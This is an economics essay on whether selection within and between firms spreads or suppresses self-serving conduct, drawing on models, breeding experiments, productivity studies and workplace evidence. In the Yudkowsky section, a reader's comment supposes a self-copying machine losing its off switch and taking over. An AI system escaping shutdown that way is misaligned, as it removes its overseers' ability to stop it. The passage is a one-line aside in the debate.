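The effect of copying depends on how fast it happens compared with competition between firms. *How evolution opens the black box of market competition*, an article by the economist Cameron Murray in Fresh Economic Thinking, has an example that can be used to work this out. Four firms have twenty employees each, who meet colleagues at random. When two employees meet, they earn 10 each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect. If only one defects, for example by sabotaging the other's work or blaming her for a failure, he earns 15 and she earns nothing.

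| Firm | Cooperators | Defectors | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Firm's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 20 | 0 | 10 | – | 200 |
| Green | 15 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 175 |
| Yellow | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 150 |
| Orange | 5 | 15 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 125 |

Defectors earn 5 more than cooperators in every firm that has both, yet the firms with more cooperators earn more in total. In Murray's market, the worst firm, orange, then closes, and the best, blue, expands to fill the gap. A second blue firm with twenty cooperators replaces the orange firm, which had five, so the number of cooperators rises from 50 to 65 of the 80 employees. The yellow firm closes next. Murray concludes that competition between firms makes them cooperative inside, and that the survivors will look as if they had been maximising profit even if they had some other aim. He expects the opposite where competition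 between firms is weak, as in monopolies and government departments.

Murray acknowledges that internal competition can be vicious. He quotes an account of Amazon in which employees could send secret feedback to one another's bosses and said they frequently used it for sabotage. But in his four firms nobody copies such conduct, even though a defector in the green firm earns 12.5 while his cooperative colleagues earn 7.5.

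If firms grow in proportion to their total payoff, and conduct inside them spreads in proportion to what it earns the individual, then cooperators' share of the next workforce equals their share of the total payoff. Cooperators earn 375 out of 650 across the four firms, so their share of the workforce falls from 62.5% to 57.7%. The between-firm term of the Price partition is +0.048, because the more cooperative firms grow faster. The within-firm term is −0.096, because defectors gain on cooperators in three of the four firms.

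Copying at full speed may be unrealistic, since people often don't know what their colleagues earn or how they came to earn it. If conduct spreads inside firms at only a fraction $m$ of that rate, the change in the cooperators' share is

$$0.048 - 0.096m$$

Cooperation rises if $m$ is below one half and falls if it is above. The example doesn't show whether $m$ is above or below one half in real firms. Van den Bergh and Gowdy leave open which kind of selection dominates, and suggest that it may depend on the firm's type and size, the market, and regulation.

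Growth in proportion to payoff is gentler than Murray's rule, under which the worst firm disappears at once. With his rule and full copying, cooperators would still increase to 74% after one round, largely because the blue firm has no defectors to copy. If one of its twenty employees is a defector, cooperators rise from 61% to 84% in three rounds, but by then every firm is descended from the blue one. Because the firms are all alike, competition between them no longer helps cooperators, while defectors continue to gain inside each firm. Four rounds later, cooperators are down to 36%. So Murray's optimistic result depends on leaving copying out, unless some firm can remain free of defectors or new differences between firms keep appearing.

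Copying the majority can reverse the outcome. Suppose that, before any firm grows or shrinks, all employees adopt the most common conduct in their firm. The green firm becomes wholly cooperative, the orange firm loses its last cooperators, and the evenly divided yellow firm stays as it is. There are still 50 cooperators, but there is now more variation between firms and less within them. If firms then grow and conduct spreads by payoff as before, with $m = 1$, the between-firm term is +0.106 and the within-firm term is only −0.038, so the share of cooperators rises to 69%. How employees choose whom to copy can therefore matter as much as how quickly they copy.

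### The hens

Writers who apply multilevel selection to business often cite an experiment with hens. In Murray's retelling, William Muir bred one line from the most productive individual hens and another from the most productive cages. After six generations, the first line had become "a nation of psychopaths" that plucked and killed one another, while egg production in the second had risen by 160%.

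*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a somewhat different comparison. Muir began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. He housed each sire family (the offspring of one cockerel) in a shared cage and selected or rejected the whole family. A later review, *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, reports nine birds per cage. The control was an unselected line whose hens were housed alone.

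Annual mortality among the selected hens, which were housed together, fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among control hens in single cages. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 a year to 237, which is the 160% increase in the popular version. Most of the increase came from hens living longer. They survived an average of 348 days of the year instead of 169, while their rate of laying rose from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred days.

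In a companion paper, Craig and Muir (1996) compared the behaviour of the selected hens with that of unselected birds from the same stock and of a commercial strain, both alone and in cages of twelve. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) write in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* that breeding from the best individuals of the same base population instead made survival worse, with more feather pecking and cannibalism. This gives the popular story some support.

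Their own experiment tested how much it matters which birds share a cage. They bred two lines of quail for weight at 43 days, in cages of sixteen. In one line, all the birds in a cage belonged to the same sire family, while in the other, no two birds in a cage came from the same family. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of breeding in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones. The breeders selected birds using information from each bird's relatives. When relatives shared a cage, that information also reflected how the cage had done, so the breeders favoured birds from families that lived well together. Muir and his co-authors estimate that basing just 20% of the selection criterion on group performance would produce nearly the best possible result.

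The breeding experiment is an analogy for firms, not evidence about them. A breeder chose which families would reproduce, and their chicks inherited the trait through genes. Employees, unlike hens, sign contracts, can learn new jobs and can leave for a better employer. Muir and colleagues say that group selection works best when groups are small, their members are closely related and seldom move between groups, and a failed group leaves no survivors to breed elsewhere. A large company meets none of these conditions, and its managers look for other jobs when it fails.

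The hens show that an individual's record can be misleading when some of it comes at the expense of others. A breeder who selects the hens that lay the most eggs may be selecting the ones that are most effective at bullying the rest. A firm that promotes its best performers could make the same mistake, but only a study of firms could show how often that happens.

### Conduct that people choose

The obvious objection is that employees, unlike hens, decide what to do. A manager pads his budget because he has worked out that it benefits him, and he'll stop when it no longer does. Incentives seem to explain this behavior without any need for selection.

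But selection can also act on differences that people create deliberately. If two managers have thought hard about how to run a unit and reached different conclusions, headquarters can still promote one of them, and younger managers can still copy him. The reasons behind his conduct don't affect whether it spreads. The process is still selection when headquarters chooses deliberately. Stoelhorst notes that Darwin took the word "selection" from breeding, where a person chooses.

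The effect of promoting a self-serving employee depends on whether his conduct lasts and whether others copy it. Suppose a padder is promoted and works out again what serves him best in his new post, as anyone else there would. Then promoting him instead of his rival has made no difference to how the post is run. But if he keeps padding out of habit or conviction, and his staff learn to do the same, the choice of whom to promote has changed the firm.

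Stoelhorst goes further and treats learning itself as selection, in which a person tries some possible behaviours and keeps those that work. This describes trial and error reasonably well, but it would settle the dispute by definition. If a manager who responds to a new bonus counts as selecting among his own behaviours, then every response to an incentive is selection and the two views no longer disagree. The term "within-firm selection" is more informative when reserved for changes in which some employees' conduct becomes more common relative to that of others.

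Van den Bergh and Gowdy are more cautious. They accept that people deliberately change their own conduct and that groups reorganise according to plans, and they expect long-run economic change to combine this with evolution. It should be possible to find out which is at work in a given firm. If all managers stop padding their budgets soon after headquarters changes the budget rules, incentives explain the padding well enough. Selection becomes more plausible if managers under the same rules differ for years, newcomers come to resemble whoever trained them, and managers keep the habit when they move to another unit.

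## The view that firms inherit too little to adapt by selection

When the worst of the four firms in Murray's market closes, the best firm replaces it with an exact copy of itself, including all twenty cooperators. Real firms can't do this, because a company that opens a second branch has to hire strangers, and the branch's manager may soon run it quite differently.

Some critics think firms inherit too little for the comparison between firms and bodies to hold. Animals have elaborate defences against cheating cells because each generation inherited the defences of the last and selection added to them. If firms inherit little, markets can't have built firm-level adaptations in the same way. Managers who pad their budgets would still cost the firm money, but they would not be undermining adaptations produced by selection between firms, because few such adaptations would exist.

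Suppose that nobody in the four firms copies colleagues and that the worst firm closes in each round. A new firm that inherits nothing starts with ten cooperators and ten defectors, while one that inherits half of the best firm's advantage starts with fifteen cooperators.

| What the new firm inherits | Cooperators at the start | After one closure | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
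| Everything | 62.5% | 81% | 94% | 100% |
| Half | 62.5% | 75% | 81% | 81% |
| Nothing | 62.5% | 69% | 69% | 69% |

Closing the orange firm helps even if its replacement inherits nothing, but only once. After that, each firm that closes is replaced by one just like it.

### Firms compared with stars

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued against corporate evolution in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). Stars that explode soon after they form are less likely to be visible tonight, so the stars we see tend to be long-lived. This won't give future stars intricate machinery for burning longer, because a long-lived star doesn't pass its features on to other stars. Yudkowsky thinks firms are in much the same position. Incompetent firms go bankrupt, which makes the survivors more competent than the average firm ever founded, but this is only one round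 of selection and its effects don't build up.

Adaptations don't build up in firms because offshoots resemble their parents too little. Much of a firm's character comes from a few senior people, who can't work at both firms after a split. If each offshoot kept 70% of what distinguished its parent, a great-great-grandchild would keep only 24%. Copying DNA introduces only about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. A gene with a 3% advantage can therefore last long enough to spread, which takes 768 generations in Yudkowsky's example, and for another gene to build on it. If a generation of firms lasted twenty years, a business practice with the same advantage would need more than 15,000 years to spread. Yudkowsky estimates that corporations have had ten generations at most.

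Firms nevertheless have complicated features, such as payroll systems and supply chains. Yudkowsky attributes these features to human intelligence and compares the contributions of design and selection in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. A test that half of all firms fail supplies at most one bit. A supply chain takes hundreds of bits to specify, and no line of firms has gone through hundreds of such tests. People worked out the supply chain by thinking, and bankruptcy then removed some of the worst attempts.

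Yudkowsky ends with seven conditions that together are enough for selection to produce complex adaptations. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) gives figures for several of them, mostly from about 36,000 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| Condition | Do firms meet it? |
|---|---|
| They replicate | Partly: they open branches and spin off divisions, but the copies are rough |
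| Their characteristics vary substantially | Yes: a British firm one standard deviation above its industry's average is over three times as productive as one equally far below |
| Their reproduction varies substantially | Yes, if growth counts: the standard deviation of growth in sales runs from about 20% in France to 40% in Britain |
| Characteristics and reproduction stay correlated | Weakly: productivity accounts for only 14% to 19% of the variation in growth |
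| Offspring inherit characteristics faithfully over the long run | No |
| New arrivals often make up much of the breeding population | Partly: many firms enter, but about half die within five years |
| All this continues through many generations | No |

Firms most clearly lack faithful inheritance and enough generations, and accumulation depends on both. This is a strong argument against selection alone building complex firm-level adaptations, but a weaker one against it producing simple changes. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that a self-copying machine that lost its off switch could take over in a single step of selection, without any new complexity.

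Padding a budget is simple too, since a manager only has to ask for 20% more than he needs. A system of audits and approvals that catches him is much more complicated. Yudkowsky's argument may therefore rule out selection as the source of such defences without ruling out the spread of self-serving conduct inside firms.

Another reader objected that firms can copy a successful idea from one another without reproducing. A third answered that firms are bad at copying. W. Edwards Deming and others had urged American manufacturers to use statistical quality control from the 1930s to the 1980s, and few companies had adopted it even after a national quality award was established in 1987.

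### Bankruptcy as a backstop

The essayist Gwern Branwen reaches a similar conclusion in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. He argues that firms vary a good deal and undergo selection but cannot replicate. If they could, a very well run company would clone itself and take over one industry after another until its own improved offspring displaced it, and all of today's firms might descend from a single company of fifty years ago. Instead, large differences in efficiency persist for years, and a division that leaves a good company may lack whatever made the company good.

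Many companies can't even replicate themselves over time. They worry constantly about preserving their culture but grow sluggish anyway. Branwen contrasts them with software, which anyone can copy exactly, so this limit on copying may not apply to firms staffed by AI.

Other things also limit how large firms grow, including competition law and the difficulty of managing a very large organisation. Fast-food chains come closer to cloning than Branwen allows, although they do it by reducing the work to what a manual can specify. Still, if good management is easy to copy, it is hard to explain why well-run firms so rarely crowd out badly run ones.

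Branwen asks the reader to imagine running a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions of decisions and eventually gets one bit of information about all of them. If the business fails, the owner can't tell whether the cause was the accountant, the location or a war abroad. Branwen doesn't conclude from this that market selection is useless.

Firms therefore rely on faster internal feedback. They count daily users, pay bonuses, hand out share options and let colleagues judge one another. This feedback can guide thousands of decisions before the firm succeeds or fails in the market, but it can be wrong, and employees can game it. Bankruptcy is a slow and wasteful test, but a firm can't game it forever. In Branwen's picture, bankruptcy constrains the faster internal process but doesn't direct it.

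Branwen illustrates this with a population of thirty AI players that learned a team game of capture the flag. Within a match, the players learned from points. These came often but were only loosely related to winning, since a player could score heavily while its team lost. After each set of matches, a slower process replaced the players that did badly with mutated copies of those that won. Firms lack the copying step, so he expects bankruptcy to maintain a baseline, or perhaps to bring modest improvement. Even that can take a long time, as it did with Sears, which declined for decades.

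A hypothetical example shows how much bankruptcy can limit padding as a backstop. Suppose that each year 5% of soundly run firms slide into general padding, and 20% of the firms that pad go bankrupt and are replaced by new, soundly run firms. The proportion of firms that pad settles at 20%, because at that point 4% of all firms start padding each year and 4% fail. If only 5% of padding firms fail each year, the proportion settles at 50%.

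No firm in this example inherits anything from another, and firms never get better at preventing padding, yet the rate of bankruptcy determines how common padding is. So even if Yudkowsky and Branwen are right about inheritance, the market still opposes selection within firms by removing some of the worst firms. By contrast, selection has refined the body's defences against cancer cells over hundreds of millions of years.

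### What a firm keeps when its people leave

In *The Firm as an Interactor*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) argue that inheritance plays a larger role. They distinguish a person's habits from the routines of an organised group. A routine is the group's disposition to act in a sequence, with one person's action prompting the next person's. A factory that closes on Friday evening still has its routines on Monday morning. When somebody leaves, the replacement learns the habits that the routine requires, so a routine can outlast everyone who started it. A firm can therefore inherit a good deal from its earlier self, even after the senior people on whom Yudkowsky's argument relies have gone.

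Routines can also spread to other firms and new plants. Hodgson and Knudsen apply a four-part test of replication: the source must help cause the copy, the copy must resemble the source, the information that makes them alike must come from the source, and there must be two where there was one. They think routines meet this test when, for example, an employee brings a method from her old firm or a company models a second plant on its first.

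They concede that habits and routines don't last as long as genes and are copied much less accurately. Pressure to conform can correct some of the copying errors. They say it is an empirical question whether the copying is accurate enough for evolution, which leaves much of Yudkowsky's objection unanswered.

Their main claim concerns what the market tests. They call the firm an interactor, which means a unit that meets its environment as a whole, so that its success or failure determines which routines become more common. Let $p_{i,j}$ be the probability that $i$ comes to an end if $j$ does, and let $\varepsilon$ be a small number. For a firm $w$, each of its routines $r$, and any other replicator or interactor $x$, they require

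$$p_{r,w} \ge 1-\varepsilon, \qquad p_{x,w} < \varepsilon, \qquad p_{w,x} < \varepsilon$$

The firm's routines must be part of it, interact with the outside world through it, and be likely to disappear if the firm does. The firm and anything outside it must be able to survive without each other, and the firm's properties must determine the expected number of successors to its routines.

A team inside a firm usually fails these conditions because it can't survive without the firm. A merger is a possible exception, since the team may survive inside the firm that bought its own. Hodgson and Knudsen compare such a team to Jonah in the whale, but they report that teams and routines seldom come through a merger intact. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024) supports their choice of the firm as the unit by observing that markets reward organisations and never directly reward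 the ideas or plans inside them.

Employees' habits also fail the conditions, because they survive the firm's death. Suppose a company's budget forms and review meetings lead every unit to overstate its needs by 10%. That is a routine, and it will probably disappear if the company goes bankrupt. But a manager who pads budgets out of personal habit will take that habit to his next job. By Hodgson and Knudsen's conditions, then, the market can select against self-serving conduct much more effectively when it is a company routine than when it is a manager's habit.

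In *Evolutionary economics and group selection* (2011), the economist Jason Collins, like Stoelhorst, questions models that treat firms, rather than the people in them, as the units. His example is Dick Fuld, who ran Lehman Brothers until it collapsed and still left with half a billion dollars. A model in which only firms win or lose would leave out Fuld's incentives. Collins suggests checking whether a model's predictions change when its units are people, although he admits adding people makes models harder to interpret.

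Schulz (2016), in *Firms, agency, and evolution*, shows that the market selects firms or offices as whole units in some cases but not in others. In his model, firms have offices, and an office does better the more employees it has who exceed expectations. The result depends on whether successful offices give rise to more offices rather than just growing larger. Even when the market does select whole units, it selects primarily among offices, and selection among firms is a by-product.

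Schulz tested the model by simulation, so it shows what can happen but not how often it does. The model also complicates the comparison with bodies, because an office can multiply by serving customers well, which helps its firm, or by drawing good staff away from the firm's other offices, which may not.

### How much ground better firms gain

Economists can measure how strongly markets favour productive firms. An industry's productivity can rise because its firms improve or because the more productive ones gain ground. Dosi and colleagues separate the two as follows:

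$$\Delta \Pi = \sum_i \bar{s}_i\,\Delta\pi_i + \sum_i \Delta s_i\,\bar{\pi}_i$$

Here $\Pi$ is the industry's productivity, $\pi_i$ is output per employee in firm $i$, and $s_i$ is the firm's share of the industry's employees. A bar marks the average over two consecutive years, and $\Delta$ marks the change between them. The first sum is the within component and the second is the between component.

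Take an invented industry with two firms.

| | Productivity | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Firm C | 100 → 102 | 50% → 55% |
| Firm D | 60 → 64 | 50% → 45% |

The industry's productivity rises from 80 to 84.9. The firms' own improvement accounts for 2.95 of the increase, and the shift of employees towards Firm C accounts for 1.95, or 40%.

The within component covers every way a firm can improve, from a new machine to a better manager, so it doesn't measure selection within the firm. If firms are the units in Price's full equation, improvement inside them is part of the transmission term.

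Dosi and colleagues applied this method to data from 2000 to 2007 (2001 to 2007 for Germany). In the median industry, the between component accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in the United Kingdom and −1% in Germany. Selection was no stronger in the freer markets of Britain and America than in France. Firms' productivity varies widely, so a lack of differences to select on cannot explain why selection was weak.

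The result for the growth of individual firms is slightly stronger, at 14% to 19% (see the table of Yudkowsky's conditions). But almost all of that comes from recent changes in productivity. A firm that has just improved tends to grow, while one that has long been better than its rivals gains almost nothing from it. This counts against cumulative selection, which requires firms with a lasting advantage to keep gaining from it.

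Dosi and colleagues could not identify true entry and exit in their data, so their figures omit bankruptcy, the test on which Branwen's argument depends. *Sources of Productivity Growth by Firm Size* (Fukao, Kim and Kwon, 2026) includes bankruptcy for Japan, with an average of about 237,000 firms a year. Until 2015, shifts towards firms that were already more productive contributed almost nothing to productivity growth. Between 2015 and 2019, they contributed substantially, as did gains in market share by firms that were improving, while the contribution from firms' own productivity turned negative.

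Exit lowered productivity throughout, because the firms that left the market were, weighted by size, more productive than their industries' averages. Mergers accounted for about half of this effect in most periods. A typical bankrupt firm was less productive than comparable survivors, but only by about 3%. Bankruptcies as a group still lowered productivity, probably because they included a few large, productive firms.

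The Japanese results give little sign that mergers spread good routines. Fukao and colleagues compared merged firms with the combined record of the firms that formed them. Output per unit of all inputs combined was lower for about four years after the merger. Output per worker later rose to about 10% above its earlier level, probably because workers had more equipment.

Other evidence points to a larger role for markets. Fukao and colleagues cite an older review that attributed about half of productivity growth in developed economies to entry, exit and shifts among existing firms, and they note that exit raises productivity in the United States and Europe. *Worker Quality, Matching and Productivity Slowdown* (2025) traces a slowdown in productivity growth entirely to reallocation across firms, as the tendency for productive firms to have larger shares of output weakened. This shows that reallocation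 can matter a great deal even when it slows productivity growth.

The size of the between component also depends on the method. Nishida, Petrin and Polanec (2015), in *Exploring Reallocation's Apparent Weak Contribution to Growth*, argue that a common form of decomposition may explain why earlier researchers found weak reallocation in 25 countries. Cherniwchan and Najjar (2026), in *Sample Bias in Decompositions of Economic Dynamics*, show that decompositions based on a sample of firms give biased shares, and that the bias makes a meaningful difference in India.

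A Spanish study compares places, which avoids decomposing changes over time. Firms in dense areas are more productive, either because they benefit from being near other firms or because tougher competition drives out weak ones. If competition were the reason, dense areas would lack the least productive firms. *Is Productivity Advantage of Cities Really Down To Shift, Dilation, and Truncation?* (2026) finds that the benefits of proximity may explain the whole advantage.

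None of these studies measures agency costs, and a firm can be productive while its managers pad their budgets. But a market should select more strongly for productivity than for any other trait. If selection for productivity is this unreliable, selection against padding is probably weaker still, because padding is only one of many influences on productivity.

### What happened when takeovers became harder

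Competition could limit agency costs even without any selection, because managers who fear failure may behave better. American takeover laws provide a test of this. In a hostile takeover, a bidder buys control of a company against its managers' wishes and, as *Playing It Safe* (2014) notes, usually replaces them. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty states passed business combination laws. For three to five years, these typically stopped a large new shareholder from merging with the company or selling its assets. Bidders often needed those assets to pay off the debt they had taken on, so the laws made many takeovers impossible.

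Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used data on individual plants to see what managers did with their new security. A company comes under the law of the state where it is incorporated, even if its plants are elsewhere, so two factories in the same town could have different protection. Comparing them would remove the effect of a local recession that hit both, and a difference that appeared after one owner's state of incorporation passed its law could be attributed to the law.

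Wages rose in the protected firms, especially for white-collar staff. The firms closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers may prefer a quiet life to building empires. This counts against Jensen's emphasis on growth, but it fits his broader point that managers with less to fear will serve themselves.

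In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, Giroud and Mueller (2010) asked whether competition could substitute for takeovers. They sorted industries by how much a few firms dominated sales. After the laws passed, return on assets (profit as a percentage of what a company owns) fell by 1.5 percentage points in the least competitive fifth of industries and by 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, in the most competitive fifth. Wages, input costs and overheads rose only where competition was weak. When newspapers first reported on the laws, share prices also fell in those industries and hardly moved elsewhere.

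The design has since drawn criticism. Many boards already had another defence, the poison pill, which lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares cheaply, so a new law may have changed little for their companies. Some states also passed their laws after a company that feared a bid lobbied for them, so the timing was not entirely random.

The staggered dates create a further problem, because the usual statistical method sometimes compares states that adopted a law later with states that adopted it early. If a law lowers profitability by one point in its first year and another point in its second, and a second state adopts it a year after the first, firms in both states lose a point that year and the comparison shows no effect. The same error can also distort the size of an effect. More than 40 later papers have also used these or similar laws to study outcomes ranging from dividends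 to innovation, and with so many outcomes tested, some will appear to respond by chance.

If the main findings hold, they are better evidence for the effect of threats than for selection among firms. The laws changed the prospects of every company they covered, whether or not a bidder appeared, and existing firms changed their behaviour within a few years. In Price's full equation, such change within firms belongs to the transmission term. An actual takeover selects among managers rather than firms, and the company often carries on under new ones.

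The result for competitive industries is harder to classify. Managers there may have stayed careful because they still feared bankruptcy, or earlier failures may have removed the firms with lax controls, leaving only firms whose routines kept costs down with or without the threat of a takeover. Giroud and Mueller's comparison doesn't separate these explanations, but following the same firms after competition eases could. If fear was keeping costs down, costs should start to rise soon afterwards under the same managers, whereas if selection had left firms with better routines, costs should stay low until those routines decay.

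## Evidence on whether self-serving conduct spreads inside firms

If employees change their conduct as soon as the rewards change, that is evidence that they are responding to incentives. Lasting differences between people under the same rules are evidence of selection, as is a gradual change in who holds which posts.

How much selection can change a firm depends on how much of the difference in conduct between the people it promotes and the whole pool of candidates lasts after promotion. Suppose 50% of candidates for senior posts pad their budgets, and 60% of those who get the posts do, a gap of 10 percentage points. If 70% of that gap lasts in the new job, padding is 7 points more common at the top than if the firm had promoted at random. Animal breeders predict improvement in much the same way, multiplying the advantage of the parents they choose by the share of it that the offspring inherit.

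### Who cheats when the checks fall

Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, tested the incentive view on employees who telephoned strangers to ask for donations. Their pay rose with the number of pledges they reported, so they could earn more by inventing pledges. To discourage this, their employer called back some of the supposed donors and counted a bad call against the employee if the donor denied pledging.

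In the experiment, the employer identified bad calls and varied how many of them it reported back to the call centres. Checks therefore seemed to weaken at some sites, but the researchers could still see how much employees cheated. The employees didn't know they were in an experiment.

Suppose a false pledge earns an employee $1 and getting caught costs her $25. If she cares only about money, she will cheat whenever the chance of getting caught is below 4%. The incentive view therefore predicts that if that chance falls from 10% to 2%, everyone like her will start cheating.

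A significant fraction of the employees made up more pledges when the checks seemed to weaken, but a substantial proportion did not. Those who made up more tended to think worse of how the company treated them in general.

The employees who responded are good evidence for the incentive view, since the same people changed their conduct when the risk changed. Those who didn't respond are hard to reconcile with any model in which all employees make the same calculation, and selection requires such differences between employees. It is less clear how long the differences last, since an employee who cheats because she resents her supervisor may stop when she gets a new one. The experiment didn't follow people's careers, so it doesn't show whether those who made up pledges were more likely to keep their jobs or win promotion.

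### Misconduct that moves with people

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Some of this may reflect where they work, since an adviser with trusting elderly clients faces the same temptation every year. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if some people are persistently more willing to cheat.

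Selection inside most of these firms seems to work against misconduct, because about half the advisers who commit it lose their jobs. Other firms then hire many of them, and those firms tend to have more misconduct already. Dismissing an offender can therefore protect a firm without reducing misconduct across the industry.

*Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) uses mergers to test whether financial advisers pick up misconduct from one another. Advisers who behave alike may simply have chosen the same employer, but a merger gives advisers new colleagues they did not choose. Advisers whose new colleagues had a history of misconduct became more likely to offend than advisers in other branches of the same firm, which received different newcomers. The effect was stronger between people of similar background.

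A pay scheme that applied to the whole merged firm can't explain a difference between its branches. Imitation is the natural explanation, though an adviser may also have learned from the newcomers how rarely anyone gets caught and responded to incentives he had previously misjudged. The misconduct is also mainly against clients, and the firm may profit from it until it has to compensate them, so it differs somewhat from a manager padding his budget at the firm's expense.

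Workers' effort also depends on which colleagues they work alongside. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009), in *Social Incentives in the Workplace*, studied workers whose pay did not depend on what their colleagues did, so they had no financial reason to match each other's output. A worker still produced more than usual alongside friends who were more able than she was, and less alongside friends who were less able. Selection depends on conduct that persists, so this influence contributes little to it because the effect ended when the friends worked apart.

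### The best seller gets the job

Promotion is the channel with the most detailed evidence. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) uses records of 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011. The firms promoted 1,553 of them to manage others. The Peter Principle is the idea that firms promote people for being good at their current job, even when someone else would be better at the next one.

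In an average month, a worker had a 0.23% chance of promotion. Doubling her sales relative to colleagues in the same firm raised that chance by about a third. Being the top seller in her team raised it more, by 0.66 percentage points, or nearly three times the average chance, after adjusting for how much she sold. This fits Wilson's principle that success depends on doing better than others nearby.

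The researchers judged the new managers by comparing each subordinate's sales under them with the same subordinate's sales under other managers. If one manager had sold twice as much as another before promotion, each subordinate sold 6.1% less under the first. A typical manager has five subordinates, so the team loses almost a third of one person's sales.

This comparison could be misleading, because a weak seller who wins promotion presumably has some other strength that her bosses noticed, and the weak sellers they passed over may lack it. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at borderline candidates who won promotion because their firm happened to be promoting a lot of staff that month. Among these, the third with the lowest sales made the best managers and the third with the highest sales made the worst. The researchers estimate that firms could raise the quality of their new managers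 by 30% if they chose them only for their ability to manage.

So firms select some kinds of employee over others, and their management is worse as a result. But they select for skill at selling, which isn't selfish. The data include one measure of a selfish habit, the share of a team's sales credits that goes to its manager, and past sales hardly predict it. A manager who had sold twice as much took a share only 0.4 percentage points larger.

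Working alone is the closest thing to a self-serving trait in the records. Over 40% of the workers had not shared credit for a sale with anyone in the past year. People in the trade call them lone wolves and say they are reluctant to pass on leads. Their monthly chance of promotion was 0.27 percentage points higher than that of colleagues with similar sales, and those who became managers seemed to lower their subordinates' sales by about 29%.

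That looks like selection for people who don't help, but the second figure is imprecise, and the researchers describe their results on collaboration as suggestive. Some lone wolves may also have been put in jobs where they had nobody to share credit with. The records don't show whether lone wolves keep withholding help once they become managers.

The firms' behaviour also fits the incentive view. Firms gave less weight to sales in promotions if they paid strong commissions, which gave them another way to motivate staff, or if their managers ran large teams, where a bad manager would do more harm. That pattern would be odd if promoting top sellers were just a mistake. Many firms may accept worse managers because the chance of promotion keeps everyone selling. Promoting people for teamwork has its own problem, since salespeople could add one another's names to sales they had made alone.

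### Rivals for the same prize

If only one of two colleagues can win a promotion, either can improve her chances by doing better work or by making the other's work worse. Using a survey of Australian workplaces, Drago and Garvey (1998), in *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, found that where promotion offered bigger rewards, people put more effort into their own work and helped colleagues less. For example, they were less willing to let others use their tools and equipment.

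This finding concerns withheld help rather than sabotage, which people are unlikely to admit to in a survey. It fits the incentive view well, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether large prizes made people less helpful or whether unhelpful people had done better in firms that offered such prizes.

Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, is a more extreme case. *Do All Companies Have to be Evil?*, in Scientific American, contrasts two of its presidents. Richard Kinder, president until 1996, questioned managers in detail about their figures, which probably made budgets hard to pad. One manager recalled that if he explained a budget number, Kinder might fetch the previous year's budget to prove that the manager had said something different then.

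His successor, Jeffrey Skilling, introduced a system that staff called "Rank and Yank". Managers rated employees from 1 to 5 relative to one another. Anyone rated 5 had two weeks to find another post in the company or leave, however good their work was in absolute terms. The company dismissed 10% to 20% of its staff every six months, and bonuses depended on the same ratings. Managers agreed to give each other's people good ratings, and employees undermined deals that colleagues had put together.

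The conduct appears to have changed when the rules did, which favours incentives as the explanation. But the system also replaced people unusually fast. If 15% of staff left every six months and the cuts fell evenly, only 27% of the original workforce would remain after four years. People who were good at trading ratings presumably survived more of the cuts. So Enron could have become more ruthless because people adapted, because less ruthless people left, or both.

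Enron is also a single case, which writers chose because it ended in disaster. Much of the evidence comes from managers' later recollections. The company's accounting fraud and change of president would have affected conduct under any rating system. General Electric ranked its managers for years without a comparable collapse.

### Fruit pickers who protected one another

Relative pay had a very different effect on a British fruit farm. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) describes how the farm at first paid pickers according to their output relative to that day's average in the same field, so the rate per kilo fell when the average rose.

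Suppose forty pickers each pick 100 kilos and earn £40, which is 40p a kilo. If all of them pick 150 kilos, the rate falls to about 27p and each still earns £40, for 50% more work. If only one of them picks 150 kilos, she earns £59.26, and her extra £19.26 comes entirely from the other thirty-nine, who lose 49p each.

The pickers would therefore all be better off if nobody hurried, and to some extent they managed this, picking more slowly when more of their friends were in the field. Partway through the season, the farm switched to a fixed rate per kilo, so one person's speed no longer affected anyone else's pay. The average picker's productivity then rose by at least 50%, and pickers no longer slowed down when friends were nearby.

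The pickers held back only where they could see one another work, and not where tall plants hid them, so kindness was not the whole reason for their restraint. The same people picked under both pay schemes, so selection can't explain the rise in productivity. The rise fits the incentive view, which predicts that the same staff will work differently when their pay changes.

The case also complicates the comparison with cheating cells. In Murray's four-firm example, a cooperator helped both her colleagues and her firm. The farm's cooperators helped their colleagues at the farm's expense, like the factory workers who held back output to protect their piece rate, and a picker who worked harder than the others to earn more was good for the farm. If selfish pickers had displaced the considerate ones, productivity would have risen. A study of selection within firms therefore has to measure how conduct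 affects the firm, because a measure of how considerate people are to colleagues could mistake a benefit to the firm for a harm, or the reverse.

### Managers who put promotion first

Employers can weigh or count what pickers and sales staff produce, but it is much harder to say what a middle manager has produced. For *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at every level of two industrial firms and a public relations agency. A former vice-president told him that what was right in the corporation was whatever one's boss wanted.

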